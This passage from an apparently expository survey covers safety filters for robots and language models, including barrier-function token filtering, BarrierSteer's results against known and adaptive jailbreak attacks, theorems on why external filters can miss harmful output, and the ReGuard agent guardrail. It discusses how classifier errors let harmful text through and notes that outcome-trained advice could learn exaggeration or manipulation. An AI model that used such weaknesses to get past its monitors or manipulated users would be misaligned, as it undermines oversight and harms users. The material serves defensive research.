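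Ahmed and colleagues tested two policies, Diffusion Policy and Crossway Diffusion Policy, each with and without the filter. The simulated arm had to lift an object, and a real Franka arm had to pick up a coloured sweet and put it in a white bin. The cluttered versions added similar objects as distractions. The table gives success rates for the largest batches, which had 120 attempts in simulation and 50 on the real arm.

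| Task | Policy | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clean | Diffusion | 68% | 99% |
| Simulated, clean | Crossway | 92% | 100% |
| Simulated, cluttered | Diffusion | 80% | 92% |
| Simulated, cluttered | Crossway | 50% | 79% |
| Real, clean | Diffusion | 70% | 85% |
| Real, clean | Crossway | 60% | 87% |
| Real, cluttered | Diffusion | 68% | 86% |
| Real, cluttered | Crossway | 59% | 84% |

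The filter helped most when conditions differed from the demonstrations. When unfamiliar starting positions, pushes during the movement and new objects were combined, the simulated Diffusion Policy succeeded in 35% of attempts without the filter and 89% with it. On the real arm, the figures were 45% and 83%. Some of the success rates without the filter varied a lot between batches, though. In the clean simulation, the same policy without the filter succeeded in 40% of one batch of 60 attempts and 70% of another batch of 100.

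These rates measure task success. Ahmed and colleagues do not count collisions, spills or other violations, so an attempt in which the arm knocked something over could still count as a success. The results also only partly support the guarantee that an arm that stays in the region eventually reaches its goal, because the filtered real arm failed in 13 to 16% of the attempts in the table. Either the arm left the region, or the region contained positions from which the policy fails. The second explanation is plausible because the filter does not model whether the gripper can grasp the object, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge.

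## Filtering text as it is generated

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model then reads the lengthened text before the next step. Writing is therefore a system that moves in steps. The state $x_k$ is the text so far, the action $t_k$ is the next token, and the dynamics are

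$$x_{k+1} = x_k \oplus t_k,$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". A filter for a car has to estimate how well the brakes will work, but a text filter can predict the next state exactly.

The constraint set is hard to define because nobody has a formula for harmless text. Researchers instead use a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to score text. They count a text as safe if its score is on the right side of a threshold, and they use the score as the barrier function.

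Viability in the strict sense is easy to achieve if the program may stop writing at any point. Every set of texts is then controlled invariant, because the program can always stay in the set by stopping, whereas a car may be too close to a wall to brake in time. But a filter is useful only if the model can go on to write something worth reading.

The state can also be something inside the model. Most language models are *transformers*, which represent each token by a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and change these vectors, called *activations*, through a stack of layers. In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso treat writing as a trajectory through the space of activations. They steer it away from regions that correspond to unwanted meanings, with a probabilistic guarantee.

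Other researchers use barrier functions and differ in what they control. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) deletes tokens from the model's list of candidates. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) steers the vector of a single added token. BarrierSteer, the method in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), corrects the vector of each new token.

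| Method | State | Action | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | The text so far | The next token | Texts that a classifier scores as positive |
| Silvestre and colleagues | The vectors of all tokens, as they pass through the layers | Moving the vector of one added token | States in which a classifier scores the last token's vector as non-toxic |
| Tran and colleagues | The newest token's vector at one layer | Changing that vector | Vectors that learned classifiers score as safe |

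### Deleting candidate tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue's filter goes through the model's candidates in order, starting with the most probable. It appends each one to the text, scores the result, and keeps the token if

$$h(x \oplus t) \geq (1-\gamma)\, h(x).$$

This is the barrier condition for systems that move in steps, and $\gamma$ is again the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. If the current text scores 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the text with the next token added must score at least 0.12. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter is a blocklist that rejects only tokens that take the score below zero. With $\gamma = 0$, no token may lower the score.

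The filter gives each rejected token probability zero. Once it has found enough acceptable tokens (30 in the experiments), it scales up their probabilities to add up to 1, and the program draws the next token from them. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that, of all the probability distributions that exclude the rejected tokens, the rescaled one is closest to the model's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

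The first test of the filter used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. The score was a small sentiment classifier's rating for "positive" minus the higher of its ratings for "neutral" and "negative". The model had to continue the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", which invites criticism. Over 100 continuations, the blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text. The filter rejected 138 with $\gamma = 0.8$ and 162 with $\gamma = 0.3$. The filter is stricter than the blocklist but can reject fewer tokens overall, because it keeps the text away from the edge of the safe set, where more candidate tokens would cross it.

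The 2025 experiment does not show this advantage consistently. It used 50 openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive tone. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the results from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 1$ (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
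| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The paper uses $\gamma$ for what is $1 - \gamma$ here. Except at the strictest setting, the results are close to those of the blocklist, so limiting how fast the score falls added little in this test. At $\gamma = 0$, the filter rejected about 350 candidates per token and took almost five times as long as the unfiltered model. The texts became much more positive but less natural. One ended in the hashtags "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

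### Steering one token through the layers

Miyaoka and Inoue's filter acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Silvestre and colleagues intervene earlier, while the vectors are still passing through the layers. In their mathematical model, time is depth in the network. The filter works as follows:

1. It places one extra token in front of the prompt.
2. As the vectors pass through the layers, each one changes under the influence of the others. The layers move every vector except that of the extra token, which the filter moves instead.
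3. A classifier reads the vector of the last token, from which the model will predict the next word, and gives it a toxicity score. The margin $h$ is a fixed threshold minus this score.
4. The filter moves the extra token in a way that satisfies a barrier condition on $h$, and stays as close as possible to what the original model would do.
5. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token in the usual way and adds it to the text. The process then starts again with the longer text.

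Step 4 needs the barrier condition twice, as the braking car did when its barrier measured only distance. The classifier reads the last token and the filter moves the first, so the filter's action doesn't appear in $h'$, the rate at which the margin changes. Silvestre and colleagues therefore define

$$h_1 = h' + \alpha(h) \qquad \text{and require} \qquad h_1' \geq -\alpha_1(h_1),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The safe set contains the states where both $h$ and $h_1$ are non-negative. It leaves out states where the text is still acceptable but the toxicity score is rising too fast, much as the car's kernel leaves out high speeds near the wall.

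This filter changes the path of the last token's vector and uses no list of forbidden tokens. If the vector is heading for a region where the model's most likely next word would be an insult, the filter moves it elsewhere, which makes the insult less likely. A random draw can still produce the insult, because the formula that turns vectors into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Miyaoka and Inoue instead delete the token, which rules it out completely, provided that the classifier detects it.

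Silvestre and colleagues prove that a suitable movement of the extra token always exists under two conditions. First, at every point on the edge of the safe set or outside it, the toxicity score must change in some direction. Second, moving the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction. They show that the second condition holds for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how tokens influence one another. It fails only where a certain determinant is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of the weights and is nonzero for one simple choice of them, so the weights that make it zero form a set of volume zero.

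"Almost every" applies to one state and one depth at a time. The exceptional weights can differ at the next state, so the result doesn't certify any particular trained model. The proof also treats the layers as a continuous motion. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain that layers resemble the short steps of Euler's method, which can match the continuous motion as closely as desired with enough layers and small enough steps. A real model has a fixed number of layers, and Euler steps can leave a set that the continuous motion never leaves, as they did with the rotating disc.

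Silvestre and colleagues left the design of the controller to later work and ran no experiments. They expect the filter to add a modest amount of computation because the constraint on the action is linear, but nobody has measured how it affects harmful output, ordinary ability or speed in a working language model.

### Keeping a distance from the threshold

A barrier condition lets the toxicity score come as close to the threshold as it likes, so a small error can push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, modify Silvestre and colleagues' filter to keep $h$ above a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without bound as $h$ approaches $\varepsilon$, such as

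$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.4 at $h = 0.3$, 2.4 at $h = 0.11$ and 4.6 at $h = 0.101$. The designer picks a target $h_c$ above the margin, and the filter makes the penalty fall whenever $h$ is below the target. The penalty then never exceeds the larger of its starting value and its value at the target, so

$$h(t) \geq \min\{h(0),\, h_c\} > \varepsilon.$$

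The theorem assumes a smooth classifier and a filter that acts continuously and with unlimited strength. At the start, $h$ must be above $\varepsilon$ and must not be falling too fast. The trajectory must also stay in the region where both of Silvestre and colleagues' conditions hold. That region can never include every state, because the vectors lie on a closed surface, where any smooth score has a highest and a lowest point, both with zero slope. Near those points, the correction can become arbitrarily large.

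Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with only two tokens, each a point on a circle. A state counted as safe if the second token was within 60 degrees of a chosen direction. The margin tightened this limit to 53 degrees, and the target was 37 degrees. They ran 150 trials with the barrier filter and with their own filter.

| Result | Barrier filter | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
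| Median smallest value of $h$ | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed it under a disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed it under a disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

The margin required 56 times as much control effort. Two of the 150 undisturbed trials came closer than $\varepsilon$, which the theorem rules out for a filter that acts continuously. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that this happened because the simulated filter held each action for a short time. The last two rows come from separate runs, 40 for each size of disturbance, in which an adversary pushed the controlled token. The simulation contained no language, so it gives no information about writing ability or speed. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed models.

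### Correcting the vector of each new token

BarrierSteer runs on language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its state is the newest token's vector at layer 20, written $z_t$, and the barrier $h(z)$ is a small neural network. To train the barrier, Tran and colleagues run the model on questions with safe and unsafe answers and record the vector at every token. Each vector gets the label of the whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe.

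These labels bring the learned set closer to a viability kernel than labels based only on the text so far, because they mark states from which harm followed. The set still differs from a kernel because each label reflects only the one continuation the model wrote, and another might have been safe.

When the barrier is negative at $z_t$, the filter replaces the last movement, $z_t - z_{t-1}$, with the closest movement $u$ that satisfies

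$$\nabla h(z_t) \cdot u \geq -\alpha\, h(z_t).$$

The corrected vector is $z_{t-1} + u$, where a formula gives $u$ without any search. Suppose the barrier falls from 0.5 to −0.3 in one token. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the new movement $u$ must raise the barrier by 0.003 to first order, so the corrected vector has a barrier value of about 0.503.

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition. A vector in the safe set therefore stays there, and any violation shrinks exponentially, as long as the barrier is smooth and the difference between successive vectors describes the motion well over one step. As with the robot arm, the filter can move the vector in any direction, so we can learn little from invariance about what kind of text the safe set corresponds to.

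To enforce several rules at once, Tran and colleagues combine barriers $h_1, \dots, h_K$ into one:

$$B(z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa h_k(z)}.$$

The combined barrier $B$ is never larger than the smallest of the individual barriers, so if $B$ is non-negative, every barrier is too. The researchers trained 14 barriers, one for each category of risk, and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined. When they used linear boundaries instead of neural networks, the share with all 14 combined was 2.9%.

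They also tested four models against attacks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The training data and most of the tests came from nine attack methods, though the harmful requests in the tests were new. A tenth, adaptive attack was optimised against the defended model and was not used in training. Each cell gives the percentage without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score | School maths score |
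|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Ordinary ability hardly changed on the three larger models, but the smallest model's maths score fell by half. Reducing $\alpha$ to a tenth of its value didn't restore the score, and three other steering methods caused almost the same drop. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 on this model cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the filtered model then refused 77% of harmless requests and its general knowledge score fell to 37.8%.

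The filter takes 2.4 milliseconds per correction on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that searches for a correction by gradient descent. Tran and colleagues describe scaling the filter to the largest models as future work.

### When the classifier is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the set of texts that the classifier labels safe. If the classifier labels a harmful text safe, the filter treats it as safe too, and can keep the model among such texts indefinitely. One continuation that passed the blocklist at every token, and that Miyaoka and Inoue count as positive, contains the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

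GPT-5-mini's grades show the same gap. The filter admitted only tokens that kept its own score positive, yet GPT-5-mini gave the filtered texts an average positiveness of only 0.35 to 0.39 at all but the strictest setting, compared with 0.24 without a filter. The gap was larger under the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer. On Gemma-2-9B, none of the known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on average, and its success rate varied widely between runs.

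Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that a perfect classifier is hard to build, and compare the task to building a good reward model for training. They argue that a separate filter is at least easy to repair, because a company can switch it off and replace it without retraining the language model. They also suggest adding filters, such as one that keeps the text readable for children. Two filters can conflict, though, as the constraints for the wall and the lorry did in the braking car example.

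Singh and colleagues' margin gives some protection against errors in the score. Their filter needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use a smooth substitute for the real one. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.06 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1, the real classifier's score still has a margin of at least 0.04. The margin doesn't help if the real classifier gives a harmful text a very good score. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety, and that it covers the vectors, not the worst case for the text.

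A filter can also block harmless text because of how it begins. Miyaoka and Inoue's example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which looks negative until the second half. Their classifier was trained on whole texts, so it may also misclassify a fragment such as "It is a".

Their solution is to look several tokens ahead. The model proposes short sequences of tokens, and the filter checks the score only at the end of each one, so the text may pass through a bad state on the way. They tested sequences of three tokens against a method that picks the best of several candidates. With two candidates at each step, 30% of that method's texts were non-positive, compared with none of theirs, and their texts were graded as more natural (0.72 against 0.59). The zero is weak evidence if they counted non-positive texts with the filter's own classifier, because the filter admits only sequences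 that this classifier accepts. Three tokens are also too few for the example, because they extend "You are" only to "You are clumsy, but".

*RBCBF* describes another approach, in which the filter can go back and rewrite text. It treats a violation at the end of a text as risk that built up along the way, and uses that buildup to choose where to intervene. BarrierSteer's labels also address part of the problem, because they count an unpromising opening as safe if the whole answer was safe.

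### A limit on filters outside the model

Better training can reduce a classifier's errors, but some errors may be unavoidable for any efficient classifier that sees only text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for certain specially constructed models.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filters that check a prompt before the model reads it, have no access to the model's weights, and run much faster than the model. It shows that for some models, there are harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut. Roughly, the model has time for a computation that the filter can't finish.

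This theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But Ball and colleagues argue that someone would have to ensure that the filter itself was safe, and that if this were possible, the filter could replace the model.

A second theorem covers filters that see both the prompt and the answer, even if they run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard while the model is running. The standard represents consequences that appear only in the real world, such as those of a complicated business plan.

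The theorems rule out a general method for building an efficient external filter that works for every model. They don't show that filters fail on any model now in use, or how much ordinary harmful text a filter would miss. Ball and colleagues accept that their constructed models may behave in contrived ways, but point out that attackers have exploited seemingly artificial weaknesses before, including in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

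Miyaoka and Inoue's classifier takes only text as input, so the second theorem limits what it can detect in the worst case. Their filter also changes the text as the model generates it, and that theorem doesn't show whether such changes would remove the hidden harm. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for filters that rewrite prompts, but their proof assumes that there are watermarks that survive the rewriting.

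None of these theorems covers filters that read activations. Silvestre and colleagues' filter and BarrierSteer use vectors that the model has already computed, so they don't have to repeat its work, and the argument from limited computing time doesn't apply to them. They could still fail if the harm doesn't appear in the vectors in a form that a classifier can recognise. External filtering is not enough for the constructed models, but nobody has shown that access to the internals would be.

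A filter that reads activations can also inherit the limits of a text classifier through its training labels. BarrierSteer learns from labels that people or automated classifiers give to finished answers. If these labellers can't recognise a kind of harm, the barrier learns to treat the corresponding activations as safe. Filters that learn from the real outcomes of actions don't depend on such judgements in the same way.

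## A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a filter that learns from outcomes. It was built for *language-model agents*, which are language models that act by writing commands, for example to click a button on a website or steer a vehicle. Filters for such systems are usually called *guardrails*. Most classify a proposed output and block it if it looks unsafe.

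Pandya and colleagues object that blocking an output is itself an action with consequences. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps going and hits the obstacle. They argue that a guardrail should predict the consequences of each action, including refusal, and substitute a safer action when the agent's choice is dangerous.

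### People as part of the system

Two of the paper's six authors, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac, set out the idea a year earlier in *Human-AI Safety*. They argue that nobody can judge an AI's output in isolation, because the harm depends on how people respond to it. In their example, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Advice to microwave the kernels in a bowl is harmless as text, but the child may pick a metal bowl. A safer answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

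In viability theory, the state would include the person's beliefs and intentions, and the person's response would be a disturbance. The safe set is then a guaranteed kernel, and the designer chooses which responses count as possible. If the designer allows for every conceivable response, hardly any answer is safe, since people can misuse almost anything. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might leave out reckless behaviour, such as doing something harmful while aware of the consequences. The guarantee doesn't cover the responses the designer leaves out, just as it didn't cover the $60 bill in the credit card example.

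The constraints cover only critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, and ordinary preferences are left to the AI's other objectives. Some critical needs are common to everyone, but the AI has to learn others from the individual, such as avoiding a food they are allergic to. The AI may also fail to notice a violation. A driving assistant can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not realise that a remark has hurt someone, so in practice the AI can avoid only the states it recognises as failures.

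### The safety value

A state is either in a viability kernel or not, which gives a learning program little to learn from. Pandya and colleagues instead use a number, the *failure margin* $\ell(x)$, which measures how far the state $x$ is from breaking a rule and is negative if the state already breaks one. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent, the budget minus the cost of the cart.

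The *safety value* is the best achievable worst margin:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{k \geq 0}\ \ell(x_k).$$

Each policy $\pi$ has a smallest margin along the trajectory it produces from state $x$, and $V(x)$ is the largest of these smallest margins over all policies. The safe set contains the states with $V(x) \geq 0$, and Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, identify it with the viability kernel of the constraint set.

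For the braking car, if the failure margin is the distance to the wall, the safety value is the car's barrier function, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. At 20 m/s on a dry road, a car 45 metres from the wall has a failure margin of 45 metres but a safety value of only 5. At 30 metres and the same speed, the failure margin is still positive, but the safety value is −10.

A filter also needs the value of each action. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the best achievable worst margin after taking action $u$ in state $x$. ReGuard uses a learned $Q$ as both the monitor and the fallback policy. It passes the agent's action if $Q(x,u)$ is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q$.

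### The equation used in training

The safety value satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\right\}.$$

A learning program that starts with a guess for $V$ and applies this equation repeatedly may not correct the guess, because the equation can have many solutions. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall, the equation becomes $V = \min\{5, V\}$, which holds for every number up to 5. A program that starts with the guess −3 would therefore never change it.

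Pandya and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99. Writing $x^+$ for the next state and $u^+$ for the next action, the equation becomes

$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x^+) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(x^+),\ \max_{u^+} Q(x^+, u^+)\right\}.$$

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. Each update brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

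The discount can hide a distant failure. Suppose a system will have a margin of 1 for the next 69 steps and then, unavoidably, a margin of −1 forever. Its true safety value is −1, but its discounted value is $1 - 2 \times 0.99^{69}$, which is just above zero, so the filter would label the state safe.

For driving, Pandya and colleagues use a version from Hsu and colleagues that also requires the car to reach a goal. Let $g(x)$ be non-negative when the car has reached it. Then

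$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\min\{g(x^+), \ell(x^+)\} + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(x^+),\ \max\left\{g(x^+),\ \max_{u^+} Q(x^+,u^+)\right\}\right\}.$$

If the episode ends before the car arrives, this equation counts the episode as a failure. The discount now makes the value too low instead of too high, and Hsu and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains no unsafe states. But the set is not quite a viability kernel, because it includes states from which the car can reach the goal but would crash soon afterwards.

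ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about a billion parameters. The model would normally compute token probabilities from a set of scores. Training turns these scores into values of $Q$, so that a negative score marks an unsafe choice. Most of the model's more than 128,000 tokens would produce gibberish, so the program considers only the most likely ones, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. During training, the simulator computes the failure margin from the true state, but ReGuard receives only a text description.

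### A car that can only steer

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s and has a turning radius of 12 metres. Every half second, the guardrail reads the positions of the car, the road edges and two round obstacles, and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end of the course without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

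Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive the whole way. They compared ReGuard with a "privileged" version that receives the true state as numbers, and with general-purpose language models given only instructions. They also trained two "myopic" policies to choose actions that a language model approved one at a time. That model had access to the privileged version's answers for one policy, but had to assess safety without them for the other.

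The last two columns of the table concern the monitor. An action counts as recoverable if the guardrail's own policy keeps the car safe when it takes over afterwards.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions approved | Unrecoverable actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic, informed judge | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
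| Myopic, uninformed judge | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the privileged version using only text. Even the privileged version failed in 13.2% of runs, perhaps because some started where a crash was already unavoidable.

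The general-purpose models did much worse, but they date from 2024 and 2025 and were not trained for the task, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Current models might do far better. The GPT-4o monitor was wrong about almost every action, safe or unsafe. Guessing would have been right more often, so the way the researchers posed the question or read the answers may have contributed to the errors.

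ReGuard's main weakness is its true-negative rate of 0.56, which means it approved 44% of the actions that led to states from which its own policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that its values are close to those of the privileged version but overestimate what its fallback can do. Its values were fairly accurate for an excellent driver, but its fallback was less skilled. The filter theorem in *Human-AI Safety* requires the monitor to predict whether the filter's own fallback will succeed, and ReGuard often makes the dangerous error of predicting success when its fallback would fail.

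### Why the stop-only monitor failed least

Next, Pandya and colleagues used ReGuard as a filter around three Llama agents with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The agents drove, and ReGuard took over only when it rejected an action. Without retraining, it gave all three agents a higher success rate than the other guardrails did.

Pandya and colleagues mainly compared the guardrail with a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They retrained the classifier on 200,000 driving examples, each labelled by whether the next state was a failure. The simulation stopped whenever the classifier rejected an action.

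The stop-only monitor had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than the unfiltered agents'. A run it stopped counted as neither a crash nor an arrival, so stopping could remove failures from the count but not add successes. Pandya and colleagues say that the monitor gets to "cheat", because the car in this test has no brakes and a real car without brakes would continue into the obstacle.

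They then replaced the stop with the recovery policy of the informed myopic driver, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Success still did not improve much, because the monitor raised the alarm too late. A car heading straight for the edge of the road needs at least 12 metres to turn parallel to it. A monitor that looks one step ahead sees only the next half second, in which the car covers 5 metres, so it allows the car to drive straight until the edge is within 5 metres, when no policy can keep it on the road.

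In effect, the monitor enforced the constraint set instead of the viability kernel. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback together, so it intervenes while the fallback can still recover.

### Eight shopping carts

In the shopping test, an agent must bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The failure margin is the budget minus the cart's total. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without special training, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five (62.5%).

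One cart held seven items priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. ReGuard and GPT-4o both left $40.94 worth of goods in the cart. Llama-3.1-8B removed the $68.50 item, then those at $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, which left $118.98 worth.

The third removal made it impossible for the agent to meet the budget. Before it, the agent could still have finished with the two cheapest items, for a total of $31.46. After it removed the $14.47 item, the agent had two removals left, and the cheapest remaining pair was $16.99 and $34.00, which comes to $50.99. A filter based on the viability kernel would have refused the third removal, but a check on the running total would have approved it because removing an item reduces the total and looks like progress.

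The test doesn't quite fit the formula for the safety value, though. The example cart starts far over budget, so if the margin counted at every step, its safety value would be negative whatever the agent did. The budget has to apply only at checkout, as it does in the measure of success, and the state has to include the number of removals left.

### Advising a driver

The last test includes the human response that *Human-AI Safety* emphasised. ReGuard now writes a sentence of advice instead of steering, and a driver simulated by Llama-3.1-8B decides what to do. An ordinary driver reads the advice, while a contrary driver follows it only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does the opposite.

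| Driver | ReGuard's advice | Reached the goal | Failed | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| Ordinary | When the monitor objects | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Contrary | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Contrary | When the monitor objects | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped both drivers, but Pandya and colleagues had put the correct action, computed by the privileged version, in the adviser's prompt. For the contrary driver, the prompt also explained that only urgent advice would work. The test therefore mainly measures how well ReGuard persuades a driver and chooses when to speak, rather than whether it can work out the right manoeuvre. When ReGuard and the untrained model both gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded 84.9% of the time with ReGuard, only slightly more than the 82.4% with the untrained model. The contrary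 driver succeeded 53.3% of the time with ReGuard and 42.9% with the untrained model.

Training on outcomes rewards whatever wording makes the driver comply. The failure margin doesn't penalise exaggeration, so a guardrail trained this way could learn to raise false alarms. *Human-AI Safety* warns of a related risk, that people could misuse models of human responses to build systems that manipulate their users.

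### What the approximation gives up

ReGuard handles uncertainty less strictly than the exact theory. The guaranteed kernel requires an action to be safe under every allowed disturbance, whereas Pandya and colleagues average the safety value over possible next states. Suppose an action leaves a safety value of 10 metres nine times out of ten and −5 metres otherwise. The average is 8.5, so the filter approves an action that leads to a crash one time in ten. Averaging did not affect how the car moved in the driving test, because each steering command had a single outcome, but it would matter with real drivers and customers. *Human-AI Safety* had called for guarding against the worst-case human behaviour, but the advice test used two fixed personalities.

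Because a neural network estimates the values, Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They suggest using statistical methods to bound the error after training. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that such assurances still allow rare disasters and are weaker than a proof that failure is impossible under stated assumptions.

Other researchers have recovered part of the guarantee. Hsu and colleagues check the learned policy's plan against a model of the system before relying on it. The same check could catch many of the unrecoverable actions that ReGuard approved, if an accurate model is available while the agent is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli combine a learning agent with a backup policy and prove a lower bound on safety even when the dynamics are initially unknown.

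ReGuard also needs a simulator that accurately predicts the consequences of each action. This is easy for a toy car or a shopping cart, but much harder for an agent that writes to a company's customers, because the simulator would have to predict how they react. Pandya and colleagues list this as an open problem, as well as the restriction of each guardrail to a single fixed specification. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping, so adapting the guardrail to every user's needs would take a lot of computing time.

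### When stopping is a sound fallback

Whether an agent can safely stop depends on what happens while it does nothing. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the system would stay within its constraints for ever if the agent took no further action, whatever disturbances occurred. A filter can then follow a simple rule:

$$\text{permit } u \text{ if every possible next state lies in } S; \text{ otherwise stop.}$$

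If the system starts in $S$, it never leaves, because the rule permits only actions that end in $S$, and stopping keeps the system there by the definition of $S$.

For an agent that edits a private document, $S$ may be the whole constraint set, since the text doesn't change when nobody edits it. For the credit card, $S$ contains only a debt of zero, because interest makes any other debt grow past the limit if the holder repays nothing. For the server whose logs fill its disk, and for ReGuard's car, $S$ is empty.

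Stopping can also become unsafe after a while, as it did for the battery robot that waited too far from its charger. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports a real case in which driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Stopping keeps a car from driving into anything, but it doesn't keep the battery charged or the road clear.

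Stopping an operation halfway can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and deletes each record before writing the new copy. If a guardrail stops the agent between the two steps, the record is lost. If the agent writes and checks the new copy before deleting the original, it can stop at any point without losing anything.

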